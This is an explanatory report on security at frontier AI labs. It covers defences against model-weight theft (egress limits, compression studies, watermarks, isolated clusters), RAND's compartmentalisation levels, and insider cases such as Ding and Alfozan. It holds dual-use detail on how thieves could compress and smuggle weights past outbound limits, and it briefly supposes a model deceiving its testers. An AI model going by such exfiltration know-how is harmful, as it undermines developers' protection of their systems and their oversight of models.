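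Jain and colleagues tested CloakLM on models with 8 to 30 billion weights. Without it, they could reconstruct parts of a model as large as 11 gigabytes from raw memory in about eight hours. With it, they could not reconstruct even 64 megabytes in that time. The dummy traffic raised the time to copy 48 gigabytes from 45 seconds to over eight minutes. Loading a model took about 1.1 seconds longer per gigabyte, but answers were no slower as long as reshuffling was rare.

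These results are encouraging for a measure that requires so few resources, but they are limited. The researchers used two existing attacks, neither designed to defeat CloakLM, and they simulated one of them in software on a small image classifier. Eight hours is also very short compared with the year that RAND allows an OC4 operation. Most importantly, CloakLM assumes that the attacker has not taken over the computer that runs the model, since that computer can locate all the pieces. Jain and colleagues describe their goal as "cost imposition, not secrecy".

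### How an egress limit works

An egress limit, which caps the rate of outgoing data, is useful even after an intruder has taken over the computer that holds the weights. A model's weights are vastly larger than its answers, so the cap can let the answers through and still make the weights very slow to steal. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections*, its May 2025 announcement of stricter security, explains that this turns the size of the weights into an advantage for the defender.

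For example, a model with one trillion weights stored at one byte each is a 1-terabyte file, or 8 trillion bits. Dividing the number of bits by the speed of the connection gives the time a thief needs to copy it.

| Limit on outgoing data | Full file | File compressed tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 8 gigabits per second | 17 minutes | Under 2 minutes |
| 10 megabits per second | 9 days | 22 hours |
| 100 kilobits per second | 2.5 years | 3 months |

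Seventeen minutes is hardly enough for someone to read an alarm and decide what to do. Nine days gives a security team a reasonable chance to stop the theft, but only if it notices. The SolarWinds attackers went undetected for 14 months, and making the full file take that long to copy would require a limit of about 0.2 megabits per second. A large and steady flow of data should be easier to notice than a quiet intruder, so a looser limit may be enough, depending on how good the company's detection is.

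In 2025, Anthropic called its limits on outbound data "preliminary" and more experimental than its other new measures. It expected to tighten them until a thief would have great difficulty removing the weights before someone noticed. To set the limits, engineers first had to find out which data normally leaves the company's systems, and this had also already helped them spot unusual traffic.

A low limit is difficult to keep when a product is popular. One estimate of ordinary use is ten pages of text per customer per day, or 240,000 bits. At that rate, a limit of 10 megabits per second is enough for about 3.6 million customers. A service with 100 million customers needs about 280 megabits per second, even if demand is spread evenly through the day. A thief who could use that entire connection could copy the example's file in eight hours.

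The company can divide the traffic among, say, 100 sites with separate limits. Leaking the file from one site would then take about 33 days, but the company would have 100 copies to guard instead of one. It can also inspect outgoing data and block anything that doesn't look like an answer, so a thief would have to disguise the weights as ordinary replies.

An egress limit is awkward for research because researchers move training data, saved models and long experiment records between sites, and some of these files are as large as the weights. They will ask for exceptions, and each exception is a possible route for stealing the weights. In 2025, Anthropic listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses" to its controls among its next tasks. An egress limit also doesn't stop an employee from carrying out a drive, or protect a research secret that fits into a short message.

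### How far a thief can compress the weights

The last column of the table assumes tenfold compression. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) investigates whether that is realistic. Developers already compress models to run them more cheaply, but a model in commercial use has to work well as soon as it is loaded. A thief can compress a model much more because they can repair the damage later with more training.

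The researchers compressed Qwen2-1.5B, an open model with 1.5 billion weights, and repaired it by training it on one billion tokens, about 0.01 percent of the data its developer had used. They then tested the model on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing earns about 25 percent. The original model, which uses 16 bits per weight, scored 56.5 percent. For comparison, they tested AQLM, a leading compression method for models in ordinary use.

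| Bits per weight | Reduction from 16 bits | Reduction from one byte | Score after repair | Score with AQLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.03 | 8-fold | 4-fold | 55.5% | 50.7% |
| 1.15 | 14-fold | 7-fold | 54.9% | 23.5% |
| 0.58 | 28-fold | 14-fold | 48.4% | 24.1% |

Brown and colleagues describe the middle row as 16-fold compression with no loss of performance, but the reduction is nearer 14-fold and the exam score fell by 1.6 points. The model also became worse at predicting ordinary web text, with the typical probability it gave to the correct next token falling by about a third. The new method is still a large improvement over AQLM, which at the same size reduced the model to guessing on the exam. Tenfold compression of a one-byte file falls between the last two rows, so the 22 hours in the earlier example are plausible for a thief who would accept a somewhat weaker model.

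The effect on a frontier model is less clear. The score of Qwen2-7B, which has 7 billion weights, fell from 70.5 to 48.5 percent at about 1.5 bits per weight. At 3 bits it was 65.5 percent, no better than with AQLM. The researchers had repaired the model with only 50 million tokens, a twentieth of what they used for the smaller model, so the experiment doesn't show whether larger models lose more performance or just need more repair.

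The study's claim of up to 100-fold compression has weaker support. It rests on Llama-3-70B, for which the researchers measured how closely the compressed numbers matched the originals but did not fully test the model's abilities. That measurement suggests larger models are easier to compress. A defender should probably plan for at least tenfold compression but treat 100-fold as unproven.

Brown and colleagues also estimated how much compression would speed up the theft of a model through a public service. They modelled a thief who controls a server but has to hide the data in replies to a small share of customers. The time needed is the size of the compressed file divided by the amount of data the thief can hide each day. Under their most pessimistic assumptions, stealing a model of 1.8 trillion weights at 16 bits each would take about 16 years if the service produces only text, or about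 six months with 32-fold compression. If each customer also receives one image a day, the theft would take about four months without compression and four days with it. With half an hour of video a day, even the uncompressed file could be stolen in under four hours.

These figures show that the kind of output a service produces can matter more than compression. The researchers suggest keeping the text model on servers that send out only text and producing images and sound on separate machines. The servers that hold the text model's weights then send out much less data.

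The chance of detection matters just as much. If the company has the same probability *p* of noticing the theft each day, a theft that takes *T* days succeeds with probability (1 − *p*)^*T*. Brown and colleagues set *p* at 0.1 percent. In the case with images, the thief succeeds 89 percent of the time even without compression, so compression adds little. With a 2 percent daily chance of detection, compression would raise the thief's chance of success from about 9 percent to 93 percent. The model leaves out some things that help the defender. For instance, sending more data per day might raise the chance of detection, and compression uses computing power on a machine the company may be watching.

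The study proposed three defences that change the weights themselves. The first is to train the model so that its weights are harder to compress. In a test on another model with 1.5 billion weights, this made compression only 3 to 10 percent harder, which would add less than a day to a nine-day theft.

In the second, the company keeps changing the weights without changing the model's answers, so that pieces stolen at different times do not fit together. The researchers found a way to undo this for a single layer with little computation. Recovering a whole model was much harder, so the method may have some value, but a company could not rely on it.

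The third defence is a forensic watermark, a hidden mark in the weights that records when and where a particular copy was made. The researchers could add one to a layer in a tenth of a second, and they recovered it without error after training the model on another 1.2 million tokens. They consider it the most promising of the three defences. A watermark cannot stop a theft, but it could help a company identify a stolen model and find out which site it was stolen from. The researchers did not test whether a thief could deliberately remove the mark. They also trained the watermarked model on far fewer tokens than the 50 million to one billion they used to repair compressed models, so the mark might not survive the kind of theft the study warns about.

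### Isolated clusters

A company can combine these measures by moving its most sensitive work to a separate group of machines with few or no outside connections. In 2025, Anthropic wrote that it might eventually have to keep weights on a network with no outside connection, and that limits on outbound data were a step in that direction.

In November 2026, Amodei described further security measures that Anthropic was taking while it delayed training its next model, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that these include highly restricted computing clusters for training and running its most sensitive models. They are supposed to make it harder for hackers to steal the weights and the technology behind them.

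Such a cluster can cut off many of the usual routes to the weights. If an attacker tricks an employee into opening a malicious email, the infected laptop should have no connection to the machines that hold the weights. The degree of protection depends on which connections remain, because software and training data still have to get in and researchers have to get their results out. The cluster also does not protect copies of the weights that serve customers outside it.

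Software from outside suppliers is a weak point even for a cluster with no internet connection, because the cluster still runs whatever its owner installs. According to Mathur, Anthropic is replacing some of this software with its own, partly with Claude's help. This reduces its dependence on suppliers but introduces new coding mistakes. Gekker and colleagues warn that AI-generated code can put vulnerable software into use faster.

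Working in an isolated cluster is quite inconvenient for researchers. They may be unable to install a new tool or look something up on the machine they are using, and they may need approval to send a result to a colleague outside. The company may also have to buy duplicate equipment, since chips inside the cluster can't easily be used for work outside it. A laboratory can limit these problems by isolating only the final weights and leaving everyday research on its ordinary network. The methods behind the next model then remain easier to steal than the current model, so Anthropic plans to move more of its research into similar environments.

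## Keeping research methods secret

An egress limit does little to protect research knowledge. A two-page description of a training method has about 5,000 characters, or 40,000 bits. A connection limited to 100 kilobits per second would take years to send a one-terabyte file, but less than half a second to send the description. An employee could also remember the method and explain it to someone outside the laboratory.

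Research knowledge is harder to confine than model weights, which a company can keep on a few servers and ban from laptops. Researchers write code on their own machines, discuss results in chat, present them in slides and remember much of what they learn. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think that isolating this knowledge completely may be impossible, and their RAND study describes what a company can do instead.

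### What RAND means by an insight

The study defines an algorithmic insight as a new technique, method or piece of design know-how that materially improves an AI system. The definition includes the idea and the code that implements it, but not weights, raw data or general knowledge that is already public.

An insight is harder to guard if it is short, if many employees need it, if it exists in many places, or if outsiders can infer it from the product. It is worth more to a thief if it applies widely and stays useful for a long time. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues saw no strong link between an insight's value and how easy it is to defend. One of their examples is the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, which was very valuable but short enough to explain in a conversation.

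The same insight often exists in several forms. A thief who wants a training recipe may be able to copy the code, steal an internal document or get a developer to describe it. For this reason, RAND describes the protection a whole organisation would need against each class of attacker, rather than matching measures to types of insight.

### How methods leak

RAND kept the 38 attack methods from its study of model weights and added six. Three involve watching or listening: from outside a building, from inside it, or over someone's shoulder. The others are poisoned training data, former employees who share what they know, and elicitation, an intelligence technique of drawing out secrets through seemingly innocent conversation. AI conferences are well suited to elicitation because researchers are used to explaining their work and may not know which details their employer considers secret.

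Some older spying techniques also become more useful. In 2014, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology recovered intelligible speech from high-speed video of everyday objects, such as a crisp packet, that vibrated as people talked. This could be enough to steal a research method, though it would hardly help someone copy several terabytes of data.

The experts RAND consulted considered attackers manipulating and recruiting people the most serious threat. They also thought even amateurs could exploit former employees, badly configured systems or compromised open-source software, because these routes depend more on the defender's mistakes than on the attacker's skill.

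These are the opinions of 20 people, not a count of real leaks. RAND counted eight with expertise in security engineering or security leadership and three in attacks that work through people, but only one in AI research and one in AI safety. The panel was therefore better placed to judge how thieves steal secrets than how the proposed rules would affect research.

### Five levels of protection

RAND's main recommendation is compartmentalisation, giving employees access only to what they need for their job. RAND's five insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5) correspond to the same five classes of attacker as its levels for weights. They add to the protection of the weights, which can themselves reveal some of the methods used to produce them. A company can still choose different levels for the two, such as level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights.

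RAND illustrated how the levels work with a hypothetical company whose training team has found a recipe that saves a lot of computing power. A researcher on the data team needs to know how the recipe depends on the training data.

| Level | Main additions | What the researcher gets | What an intruder gets from her team's systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Intrusion detection; secrecy agreements that cover insights | The full recipe | Every team's methods |
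| ISL2 | Need-to-know sharing; encrypted disks; exit procedures for leavers | A summary, after her manager asks the other team | Her team's methods and the summary |
| ISL3 | Formal compartments with codewords; monitored transfers; no personal devices | A cleaned-up summary through a logged channel | The same, but repeated requests to other teams raise an alarm |
| ISL4 | Separate encryption keys; two approvers; strict travel rules | A summary with a hidden mark that identifies her copy | The same, but a leaked copy can be traced |
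| ISL5 | Separate buildings and suppliers; government-style clearance; no remote work | A summary on a drive, handed over under a two-person rule | The same, with no digital route to the other team |

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect ISL1 and ISL2 to cause little inconvenience and ISL3 to cause noticeably more, though they compare ISL3 to what security-conscious defence contractors already do. ISL4 and ISL5 would change how a laboratory works. At ISL4, staff would have to report certain relationships and let the company review what they publish. At ISL5, the company might ask some staff to live on site.

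The example works only if a summary is enough. If the training team misunderstands the question or leaves out an important detail, the data researcher may not be able to tell.

### OpenAI's shared repository

Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters that the company stored most of its code in one shared repository, or "monorepo", according to a report that NDTV republished in November 2026. Anyone with access to the code could see details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. In the past, the company also kept much of its research documentation on Slack, a workplace chat service, and GitHub, a platform for sharing code.

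*Reflections on OpenAI*, a former engineer's account from July 2025, likewise describes a giant monorepo and a company that ran almost entirely on Slack. He was not writing to criticise OpenAI's security, so his account is useful confirmation. He also mentions several Slack workspaces with different permissions, which suggests some information was already restricted.

OpenAI told Reuters that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls. It said the monorepo does not contain all of its code, its model weights or other critical details of its models. The company and one of the five sources also said it has restricted access to sensitive work.

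Both accounts can be true. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025), which summarises a Financial Times report, describes "tenting", a system in which only approved members of a project can see its code and data or discuss it. OpenAI used tenting for o1, a model it developed in 2024. The company may therefore have had something like ISL3 for a few projects and closer to ISL1 for many others. Outsiders can't check which methods were better protected. Even if the assurance about weights is true, an intruder could learn a lot from the code alone.

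The monorepo's size and disorder may once have deterred intruders. The former engineer found half a dozen libraries for the same kind of task, and code by Google veterans next to throwaway experiments by new PhDs. An intruder would have needed a lot of time to find anything valuable. Specialists call this security through obscurity, and it works only as long as searching is slow.

AI agents make searching a codebase cheap. An engineer who reads 1,000 lines an hour would need 50,000 hours, or about 25 working years, to read a repository of 50 million lines. At ten tokens per line, a model would process 500 million tokens, which would cost under $2,500 at the price RAND gave in 2024. An agent that follows promising leads would need to read only a fraction of that. In 2025, the former engineer already considered Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, really good at finding its way around a large codebase.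 The danger extends beyond employees, since outside researchers got into the monorepo in July 2026.

An intruder may be able to use the company's own coding assistant instead of bringing an agent. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that such an assistant can reveal restricted methods if it has wider access than the person using it. The company can give the assistant only that person's permissions, but this achieves little if everyone can read nearly everything. At ISL4, RAND would also ban coding assistants that run outside the company's own systems.

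Defenders can use the same tools. Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models search the company's systems for excessive permissions and unintended connections. These searches should make overly broad access easier to find, but someone who understands the projects still has to decide which colleagues should lose access, and those colleagues may object.

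### What compartments cost

Tenting made it harder for OpenAI's teams to work together and slowed development, according to the Financial Times' sources. One of them said that at first "you either had everything or nothing", but the company later gave more people access to just the parts they needed. Some of these problems may therefore come from setting the limits on access badly, which a company can correct with experience.

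The former engineer's account of Codex's launch suggests how stricter boundaries could slow work. His team asked for help from ChatGPT engineers, got two the next day, and built the product in seven weeks. Under ISL3, the two engineers might first have needed formal approval, training and new secrecy agreements. Under ISL5, moving between the most sensitive compartments would require a formal review and perhaps a waiting period.

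Compartments also reduce the number of people who can notice a mistake. A researcher who has seen a similar experiment fail can warn another team only if she knows what that team is doing. The former engineer thought the best research managers connected many separate efforts and combined them in a larger training run, which is difficult for someone with access to only one. Open access does not guarantee coordination, though. OpenAI had three or four prototypes of Codex before it settled on one.

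Secrecy may also make recruitment harder. Reuters reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to keep a fairly open research culture to attract employees and encourage the creativity that leads to breakthroughs. Many AI researchers come from universities and are used to discussing their work freely. ISL5 would limit access to people cleared by a single country, which would exclude many foreign researchers. City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle* adds that fear of espionage can turn into suspicion of staff of Asian descent, who make up a large part of Silicon Valley's technical workforce.

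Supporters of stricter rules answer that a laboratory gains little from working fast if a rival can take the results. Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at OpenAI, made this point in the title of a 2023 internal memo, "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab". Will DePue, who left the company in April 2026, wrote that competition is so tense that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". In response to the employees' criticism, OpenAI said that it invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states.

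Some investors doubt that research secrets are still OpenAI's main advantage. In The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026), Jenny Xiao, an investor and former OpenAI researcher, says the company's real strength is the hundreds of millions of people who use ChatGPT. If she is right, the commercial case for strict secrecy is weaker, but the national security case is unaffected, because a foreign government can use a stolen method without winning over ChatGPT's users.

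Nobody in this debate gives figures for how many weeks researchers lose to compartments or how many errors compartments hide. RAND's experts mostly agreed that the threat was real and that strong security would be expensive, but they disagreed about whether the protection was worth the disruption.

### Safety problems behind the same walls

Secrecy can also hide safety problems from people outside the company. The former engineer wrote that many people at OpenAI worked on safety, but that most of their work was unpublished and the company should do more to release it. Outsiders can't check unpublished research, and other developers can't adopt its solutions. Inside the company, compartments mean fewer employees know enough to recognise a problem and report it.

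A company can often reveal a problem without revealing its methods. For example, it can report that a model deceived its testers without saying how it trained the model. Other people can then look for the same behaviour, although they may need to know more about the training to find the cause.

The choice is harder when a safety technique also makes models more useful. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, made models both safer and more useful. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that anyone who had obtained it before publication could have improved every language model they trained from then on. Keeping it secret would have preserved that advantage but left other developers' models less well behaved. RAND takes no position on which insights companies should share.

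### What a laboratory cannot keep

Jerry Tworek, who led the development of o1, left OpenAI in January 2026 after nearly seven years to explore research that was hard to do there, according to TechBriefly's *openai loses safety and economics leads to rivals amid chatgpt pivot* (2026). Nothing suggests that he has disclosed any secrets, but restricting who knew about o1 could not stop him from taking his knowledge with him. The same article reports that Andrea Vallone, who led research on how ChatGPT responds to users in mental distress, went to Anthropic.

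Former employees still remember the methods that a secrecy agreement forbids them to disclose, and they also know what did not work. A researcher who steers new colleagues away from a failed approach may save them months without saying anything that a court would recognise as a trade secret. General engineering knowledge spreads even more easily. OpenAI hired many engineers from Meta, and a former OpenAI engineer noticed that much of the company's infrastructure resembled Meta's, including an in-house version of TAO, a Meta data system.

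Rivals can also discover a method independently. Even within OpenAI, unrelated teams often arrived at similar ideas. A product can also give rivals a hint. Once a company releases a model that reasons at length before it answers, rivals know such a model is possible.

RAND reports that from 2012 to 2023, better methods halved the computing power language models needed for a given performance about every eight months. A secret that halves the computing power a company needs therefore gives it a lead of roughly eight months over a rival who improves at that average rate. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think some insights stay valuable for only weeks and others for years. The isolated buildings that ISL5 requires can take years to prepare, so a laboratory won't yet know which methods they will protect when it decides whether to build them.

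## Insiders, false applicants and the vetting of staff

Compartments and egress limits restrict what employees can reach, but some people need access to the secrets to do their work. The term "insider" refers to a person who deliberately misuses legitimate access. It excludes someone who carelessly pastes a password into a shared document, although that can do just as much damage.

An opportunist acts for private reasons, such as money, a grievance or a plan to start a company. A recruited insider agrees to help an outsider, often for pay. A coerced insider gives in to threats, perhaps against relatives abroad. A planted insider takes the job in order to misuse it.

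| Kind | When the intention starts | What might reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Opportunist | During employment | Unusual downloads; undeclared outside business |
| Recruited | After an outsider's approach | Unexplained payments; a colleague's report |
| Coerced | After a threat | The employee's own report, if reporting feels safe |
| Planted | Before the application | Identity checks; calls to past employers |

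Of the four types of insider, only the planted one already plans to misuse their access when applying. For the other three, a check before hiring can at best find debts, past misconduct or outside interests that might make someone easier to tempt or pressure.

According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Ahmad Abouammo*, Saudi officials recruited two Twitter employees, Abouammo and Ali Alzabarah, who gave them private information about users, including critics of the Saudi government. Prosecutors also accused Abouammo of giving the FBI false documents about payments from a Saudi official. A jury convicted him in 2022.

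### The Google engineer

On 29 January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, of seven counts of theft of trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which is theft meant to benefit a foreign government. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage* summarises the evidence.

Between about May 2022 and April 2023, Ding uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential documents from Google's network to his personal cloud account. Around June 2022, he was discussing a job as chief technology officer of a young Chinese company. By early 2023, he was founding an AI company in China and acting as its chief executive while still working for Google. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. Late in 2023, he applied for a Shanghai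 "talent plan", a government scheme that encourages people to bring their skills to China. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the documents to his own computer.

The documents described the machines on which Google trains and runs large models, including its own chips, its network cards and the software that makes thousands of chips work together. At 2,500 characters a page, 2,000 pages of plain text come to about 5 megabytes, which he could have sent in under seven minutes even if outbound traffic had been limited to 100 kilobits per second.

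Ding fits the definition of an insider, but he doesn't fit neatly into any one of the four kinds. He was building his own company, as an opportunist might. He also sought support from the Chinese state and, according to the trial evidence, intended to help two entities that the Chinese government controls. The Justice Department does not describe any official asking him to take the files.

Ding's uploads went on for about 11 months, and he still had his job eight months after they ended. Checks before hiring could not have found his company, because he founded it after he was hired. Requiring staff to declare outside work, and backing this with searches of company registers, might have revealed it later.

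The Washington Times (2026) reports that the Justice Department called this the first successful prosecution related to AI theft by China. This is weak evidence of how often such thefts happen, because a prosecution succeeds only if a company notices and reports the theft and prosecutors can prove it. The first indictment, announced in March 2024 in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*, contained four counts of trade secret theft. Prosecutors added the espionage charges 11 months later.

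### The OpenAI engineer

Prosecutors have charged Abdulrahman Alfozan, a former OpenAI engineer, with using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations. He has pleaded not guilty, and no court has convicted him.

Alfozan is a 35-year-old Saudi national who joined OpenAI in July 2025. *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond* (Combs, 2026) reports that his LinkedIn profile lists earlier work at Meta. According to AP's *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room*, OpenAI found an audio recorder on 30 September 2026, hidden in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a conference room television. Engadget's *OpenAI says it found a 'sophisticated recording device' hidden in its offices* (2026) adds that people often discussed research, product plans and dealings with governments in this room.

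The room had no camera. Cameras elsewhere showed Alfozan near it about six times in September, although he was not authorized to use it. OpenAI then installed a camera, which, according to the FBI, recorded him entering and checking behind the television. On 5 October, he allegedly left a bag containing his wallet, his identification and a second recorder elsewhere in the building. Federal agents arrested him on 9 October, and OpenAI fired him.

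Alfozan's motive remains unclear. In October, prosecutors said that a member of the Saudi royal family had tried several times to recruit him for an AI project in Saudi Arabia. They argued that recording the meetings was a crime whether he wanted to improve his own business prospects, help a foreign government or both, according to AFP's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*. In November, they said they knew of no evidence that he had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted as a foreign agent.

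A week later, a prosecutor told the court that investigators had found 540 recordings on one of his devices, including dozens of OpenAI meetings, and trade-secret material on his computer. The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ* reports that the judge released him on a $1 million bond and said there was "no spy story". His lawyer expects most or all of the government's concerns to "prove illusory". KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* reports that prosecutors then asked for his return to custody, with a hearing on 3 December. The court has set the trial for 20 January 2027, though the defence plans to ask for a delay.

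OpenAI said it had no indication that Alfozan improperly accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data. This can be true even if prosecutors are right about the trade secrets, since a recording of executives discussing research is none of those. OpenAI believes the recorder had been there for only about two days when staff found it. One room is unlikely to hold dozens of meetings in two days, so if the prosecution's count is correct, some of the recordings were probably made earlier or elsewhere.

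Alfozan had legitimate access to the building but not to the room, so part of the alleged conduct resembles an intrusion. Alfozan still fits the definition of an insider if "access" includes a badge that lets someone get near things they are not allowed to touch. A security team that monitors only how employees use the permissions it gave them would miss this kind of misuse.

### Applicants with false identities

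CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic expects some people to apply for jobs under false identities to reach its data, and that outsiders might put pressure on existing employees. The warning appears in the company's share prospectus, the document that describes a company to investors before it sells stock. Companies list even remote risks in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, but this warning is more specific than most. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, quotes Anthropic as writing that "we have been" targets of such applicants. Anthropic doesn't say in the quoted passage whether any of them got a job.

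The best-known false applicants work for North Korea. American officials have said for several years that North Korean computer specialists get remote jobs at foreign companies and send most of their wages to their government. A worker applies in the name of a real American. The employer posts a laptop to an address in the United States, where an accomplice connects it to the internet so that the worker can control it from abroad. In July 2025, a federal court sentenced Christina Chapman, who kept such laptops at her home in Arizona, to eight and a half years in prison. According to prosecutors, her scheme used the stolen identities of 68 Americans, deceived more than 300 American companies and brought in over $17 million.

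Most of the North Korean workers hired under false identities seem to want the salary, but they also get an employee's access. In January 2025, the FBI warned that some had copied their employers' code to personal accounts and demanded money to keep it private. The scheme is a state operation that sends many applications to many employers, so it works well against companies that hire quickly and never meet their staff.

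The simplest check is to meet the applicant. An employer can compare the person's face with an official identity document and with recordings of the interviews, because one person sometimes takes the interview and another does the job. It can look up former employers' telephone numbers itself instead of using those on the CV, and hand over the laptop in person. After hiring, it can check for software that lets somebody else control the laptop, and for logins from places where the employee shouldn't be. The FBI also advised employers to look for applicants who share CV text or contact details.

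A criminal record check does little to expose a stolen identity, because it returns the record of the identity's real owner. Video interviews are also becoming weaker evidence as software for altering faces and voices improves. At best, these checks show that an applicant is the person named on the documents, so a foreign agent who applies under their own name, with a real degree and references, passes all of them.

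### From application to departure

An insider-risk programme covers everyone who works for the company, including contractors, from application to departure. Its parts usually belong to different departments, such as personnel, legal, physical security and information technology. One of its main tasks is to make sure that these departments share information with each other.

Once the company knows who an applicant is, it can usually confirm their degrees and past jobs, search court records and sanctions lists, and ask about outside businesses and payments from foreign governments. Anthropic tells American applicants in its privacy policy that it may be unable to employ someone who withholds certain personal information. The questions about outside interests are worth repeating every year, because Ding's company did not exist when his thefts began.

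New employees should get only the access their role requires, as under the compartmentalisation RAND recommends for research. When people change jobs, they also have to lose the access they no longer need. An engineer who keeps every permission while moving through four teams in three years may end up with more access than the chief scientist. Managers are quick to request new permissions because work stops without them, but unneeded ones are easy to overlook.

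Two-party approval forces an opportunist to find an accomplice. It can also help an employee who is being coerced, because they can truthfully tell the person threatening them that a colleague would have to agree. It works for actions that pass through a controlled system, such as copying model weights, but it cannot prevent an employee from photographing a screen or remembering a conversation.

Monitoring means collecting records of what people do on company systems and looking for patterns that need an explanation. The Alfozan complaint shows why this is difficult. Alfozan allegedly asked an internal tool about building addresses, meeting rooms, their capacities and their calendars. According to NDTV, he also used an employee AI tool to find out about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and who was likely to meet Saudi ministers there. Any one of these questions could come from someone organising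 a meeting. They look suspicious together, especially next to badge and camera records, but an analyst has to combine records from several systems to see this.

AI models can help with that task. OpenAI says it used its own to understand the recorder and trace it to an employee, but that investigation began with a physical object. Finding a suspect before anyone has found a device is much harder, because the software has to search everybody's ordinary behaviour without a specific clue to start from.

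Office sweeps, which specialists call technical surveillance countermeasures, are searches for hidden microphones, cameras and transmitters. NBC DFW reported in 2025 that Anthropic had planned such searches in a policy from the previous October. A sweep only shows the state of a room on one day. If a company sweeps a room every 30 days and someone plants a recorder at a random time, it will stay there for an average of 15 days before the next sweep. A radio detector will also miss a recorder that stores sound on a memory card and transmits nothing, so the team has to search behind the furniture as well. It is cheaper to prevent people from planting devices by locking meeting rooms, keeping a record of who enters and covering unused sockets.

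When someone leaves, the company closes their accounts, collects their equipment, reminds them of their duty of secrecy and reviews what they have recently downloaded or sent out. Many companies begin this review when the employee resigns. In Ding's case that would have been too late to stop the theft. A review of his last two weeks might have found the final download, but finding the first uploads required going back 20 months. When a company dismisses an employee under suspicion, it needs to be able to close all their accounts within minutes.

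### Former intelligence officers and divided offices

In November 2026, the Financial Times reported that laboratories were hiring people from American intelligence agencies to run some of this work. According to Constantin's summary, OpenAI has recruited from the CIA, and Anthropic has hired former intelligence staff to watch its employees in "internal risk" roles. The newspaper relied on a person familiar with each company's plans. Some appointments are public. In August 2025, OpenAI made Aristedes Mahairas, who spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, its global head of corporate security. David Cohen, twice deputy director of the CIA, sits on an Anthropic advisory council.

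The Financial Times also reported that OpenAI and Meta restrict access to parts of their offices. OpenAI has turnstiles and "tented spaces", and it keeps private meeting rooms in a separate area from public ones, with different entry rules. Meta's Superintelligence Lab occupies a building in Menlo Park that other employees cannot enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

Former intelligence officers know how foreign services choose a target, build a friendship and turn it into an obligation. Few engineers know this. But an intelligence agency investigates its staff with legal powers that a company lacks, and its employees accept intrusive rules as part of the career. A former officer who expects AI researchers to accept similar rules may frighten away people whose cooperation the security programme needs. Foreign employees might also wonder whether a security department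 full of former American officials would pass their personal information to the US government.

It is too early to tell whether these measures work. Mahairas had been at OpenAI for more than a year when someone hid the recorder. His team might have found it because of improvements he made, or the improvements might not have reached that room, which had no camera. Constantin's article doesn't date the turnstiles, so they may have been installed before or after the incident.

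### One spy among 5,000 employees

Suppose a laboratory has 5,000 employees and one of them is a spy. A screening test that wrongly flags 1 percent of innocent people will flag about 50 of the other 4,999. If the test also has an 80 percent chance of catching the spy, the chance that a given flagged person is the spy is about 1.6 percent (0.8 divided by 50.8).

A better test helps but doesn't solve the problem. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent, the company would flag about five innocent people, and each flagged person would have about a 14 percent chance of being the spy. Alternatively, the company could give the 50 or so people flagged by the original test a second one that is just as accurate and makes unrelated mistakes. This would flag an average of 0.5 innocent people and raise the chance that a flagged person is the spy to about 56 percent, but the probability of catching the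 spy would fall from 80 to 64 percent. In practice, the two tests would probably make some of the same mistakes. Someone with a large family abroad might fail both because of the same telephone calls and bank transfers.

How the company handles the 50 names therefore matters more than the test. If an analyst spends two hours on each person's access records and finds an innocent explanation, the screen takes about 100 hours of work and does little harm. If managers quietly keep all 50 away from important projects, they damage 50 careers and may still have missed the spy. If the company repeats the test every year and the test's mistakes are independent from one year to the next, about 245 innocent employees will have come under suspicion at least once after five years.

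### The dispute over vetting

Supporters of stricter vetting can point out that one insider may be enough to lose a secret, that foreign governments have good reason to seek such secrets, and that banks and defence contractors already question their staff about money and outside interests. In both criminal cases, an engineer was in contact with people abroad about other AI work, so questions about outside ventures are relevant to the job.

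A company cannot vet its staff as thoroughly as the US government can. Before the government grants someone a clearance to see classified information, its investigators interview neighbours and former colleagues and can search intelligence files. Lying to them is a crime. Private employers have none of these powers, and federal law forbids most of them to require lie-detector tests. The government generally clears people only for work that involves its own secrets, so a laboratory can't ask it to clear the whole research staff. The SL5 standard leaves open whether private checks can ever be good enough without this help.

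Clearance also fails sometimes. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, sold secrets to Moscow for nine years and passed two lie-detector tests during that time. The US government gave Alfozan permanent residence in 2020, a decision that involves background checks. He was close to becoming a citizen when agents arrested him, according to Metz and Mekelburg in *OpenAI staffer accused of planting recording device in office denied bail*.

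His immigration status also shows a problem with checking employees by nationality. A rule that covered only foreigners would not have applied to him if he had become a citizen before seeking the job, and it would not have applied to Abouammo, who was an American citizen when he passed information to Saudi officials. Such a rule might also be illegal, because US law generally forbids employers to discriminate by national origin and often by citizenship, with exceptions for some jobs that involve government secrets.

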